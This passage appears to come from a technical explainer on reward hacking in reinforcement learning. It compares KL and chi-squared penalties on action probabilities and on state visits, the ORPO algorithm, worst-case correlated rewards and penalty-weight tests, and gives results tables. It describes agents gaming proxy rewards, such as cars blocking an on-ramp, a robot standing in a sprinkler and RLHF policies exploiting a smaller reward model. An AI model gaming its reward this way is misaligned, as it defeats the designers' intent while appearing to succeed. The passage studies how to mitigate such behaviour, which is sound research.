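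Laidlaw and colleagues prove this with four states. Two of them never lead to another state, and the true reward and the proxy agree on both. In the third state, the agent can stay or move to the fourth, from which it never returns. The true reward is higher in the third state, while the proxy is higher in the fourth. Suppose γ = 0.99, the correlation is 0.5, and the reference policy leaves the third state 1% of the time. A new policy that leaves 2% of the time reduces the third state's share of visits from 12.5% to 8.3%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over visits, is only 0.0003, while the divergence between their shares of visits is 0.014.

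If γ = 0.999 and the chance of leaving goes from 0.1% to 0.2%, the shift in visits is almost the same, but the penalty on action probabilities is ten times smaller. A γ close enough to 1 can therefore make the harmful policy attractive under any penalty of this type. The theorem covers every *f*-divergence, including KL and chi-squared, and any increasing function of one. In this example, the chi-squared penalty on visits makes the harmful policy unattractive, since the penalty of 0.144 exceeds the proxy gain of 0.083.

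The distinction disappears when each run consists of a single action. RLHF usually treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action, so the two kinds of divergence are equal. For KL, they remain equal if each word fragment counts as an action, because only one sequence of fragments leads to any given text. They generally differ when the model holds a conversation or uses tools, because the environment's replies can be random.

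The choice between KL and chi-squared matters even in the single-action case, because KL penalises the logarithm of the ratio p/w, while chi-squared penalises the ratio itself. SM visits 1S 150 times as often as the policy that stays 1% of the time. The logarithm of 150 is only about 5, so a KL penalty can be too weak to deter an agent from a rare pair with a high proxy reward.

### Experiments with penalised visits

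The ratio p/w is not available directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a neural network trained to distinguish the current policy's visits from the reference policy's. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), alternates between training the discriminator and training the policy on the proxy minus a penalty based on the estimated ratio.

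They tested it in five environments where optimising the proxy leads to hacking. In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars learn to block a motorway's on-ramp, which raises the average speed while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. The pandemic proxy omits the political cost of restrictions, and the blood glucose proxy prioritises the price of insulin. In the gridworld, a robot that should water tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. For RLHF, a large reward model serves as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median true return over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

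| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
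| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

The evidence for penalising visits is strongest for glucose, where penalties on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy, while the chi-squared penalty on visits closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. For traffic, the chi-squared penalty on visits closed 84% of the gap, but penalties on actions did nearly as well. For the pandemic, it closed only 11%. Chi-squared is only slightly better than KL, except in the gridworld, where its advantage is larger.

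The paper also reports results for penalising visits to states while ignoring the actions, and these were less consistent. With KL, this variant gave the best pandemic result (−10.24), but with chi-squared it did worse in traffic than either action penalty.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose each penalty weight using the true return. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do this. The comparison between methods is fairer than the absolute results, since the weights for every method were chosen this way. Laidlaw and colleagues also report that penalties on visits worked over a wider range of weights, which matters more to a designer who has to guess the weight.

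### The worst case over all correlated rewards

Liu and colleagues replace the bound with the exact worst case over all rewards that have correlation c with the proxy. In the notation above, their agent maximises

c (p · Z₁) − √(1−c²) · √( χ² − (p · Z₁)² ).

This objective has the same form as the earlier worst-case objective for a cone of rewards around the proxy. The cosine of the cone's angle is c, the distance from the reference policy is √χ², and the component of that distance in the proxy's direction is p · Z₁. This objective measures distance differently because it divides by w, which stretches the space of visit counts so that a small step towards a rarely visited pair counts as a long one.

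The comparison also reveals how the two bounds are related. Both are positive exactly when

(p · Z₁) / √χ² > √(1−c²),

which is the stopping rule's test, proxy gain per unit of distance against the sine of the angle, in the stretched space. The two methods therefore certify the same policies as improvements. They differ in how much improvement they promise and so in which policy they prefer. For the policy with a true return of 0.73 in the example above, the exact worst case guarantees a gain of 0.17 instead of 0.15.

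If the reference policy never visits a pair, the correlation under that policy puts no limit on the true reward there, and the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. In theory this keeps the agent away from such pairs, but Liu and colleagues found that ORPO policies still visited some of them because the discriminator had too little training to recognise how unusual they were. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case return. The guarantee still depends on detecting rare pairs, so it is weakest where they are hardest to detect. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, no policy appeared to visit new pairs, but the researchers suspect that the discriminator may have missed rare events.

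With the same discriminator training, the new method still had a better worst-case return than ORPO, and its true return stayed competitive. The better worst-case return is unsurprising, since the method trains for that measure. A more independent test used 1,000 rewards sampled at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic simulations. The new method's policies had higher and steadier average returns over a wide range of levels, although the differences in average return shrank as the correlation fell.

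### Whether any penalty weight is right

A penalty strong enough to prevent hacking may also prevent the agent from reaching the best policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested for this in four gridworlds. For each of 10 random seeds, they trained a hacking policy on the proxy, an optimal policy on the true reward, and a safe policy in a version of the environment where hacking was impossible. Using the safe policy as the reference for the penalty, they checked whether any positive penalty weight would rank the optimal policy above the other two.

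Such a weight must be small enough that moving from the safe policy to the optimal one is worthwhile, and large enough that moving on to the hacking policy is not. It exists only if the first move gains more proxy return per unit of divergence than the second. If the hacking policy has a higher proxy return than the optimal policy and is also closer to the safe policy, no weight works.

The trained networks output action values, so the researchers had to convert these into stochastic policies. One method used a softmax, which favours actions with higher values. The other took the highest-valued action except in 5% of choices, which were random. The table shows the share of seeds for which a suitable weight existed.

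| Policies and divergence | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In 9 of the 16 cases, no seed had a suitable weight. The results also depend heavily on how the researchers made the policies random, so the individual percentages are not very reliable.

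The test is strict because it compares only three policies. It also fails in the two-state example with the proxy (0,2,1,0) and a uniform reference policy, where the weight would have to be below 0.5 to rank MM above the uniform policy and above 2.2 to rank it above MS. Yet the recommended penalty in that example led to a different policy that raised the true return from 0.5 to 0.73. The gridworld results therefore show that a penalty often can't select the best policy, but they don't rule out an improvement on the safe one.

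The researchers also tested an alternative to their own method that needs no penalty. It predicts how learning from each surprising new experience would change the policy, and discards the experience if the change would lower the return as the agent currently estimates it. Policies trained this way did about as well as those trained on the true reward. But the method needs initial data free of hacking, and most of the experiments used the environment's true dynamics to make the predictions. It also fails if the agent has already learned to value the hack, as it would in the boat race, where collecting bonus items is part of normal play.

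### The knowledge each method requires

| | Angle-based stopping rule | Penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | A bound on the angle, which depends on every pair | A lower bound on the correlation under one policy |
| Environment | Transition probabilities, or good estimates of projected rewards | Samples from the reference policy and the current one |
| Guarantee | No step lowers the true return | The final true return is at least the reference policy's, if the bound is not negative |
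| Behaviour new to the reference policy | Allowed if the step passes the test | Never certified |

A designer can estimate a correlation by running the reference policy and asking experts to rate what it does. Estimating an angle would also require ratings of behaviour that no existing policy shows. The penalty is therefore more practical when a trusted policy already does the job fairly well and the aim is a modest improvement. The correlation estimate still has to be accurate, and one from a small sample is most likely to be too high when the proxy's errors are large and rare. A designer who suspects such errors should choose a larger penalty than the estimate implies, or use a reference policy that tries unusual actions more often.

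The penalty doesn't help when the reference policy performs poorly and takes too few of the available actions. If the reference policy is SS, it never moves and never earns any true reward. R0 is then constant on everything it visits, so the correlation is undefined, and every improvement requires moving out of state 1, which SS never does. The angle-based rule can still help. With the proxy (0,4,1,0), the step from SS to MM has the same direction as the step from the uniform policy to MM, which passed the test, so the rule allows the agent to move directly to the best policy.
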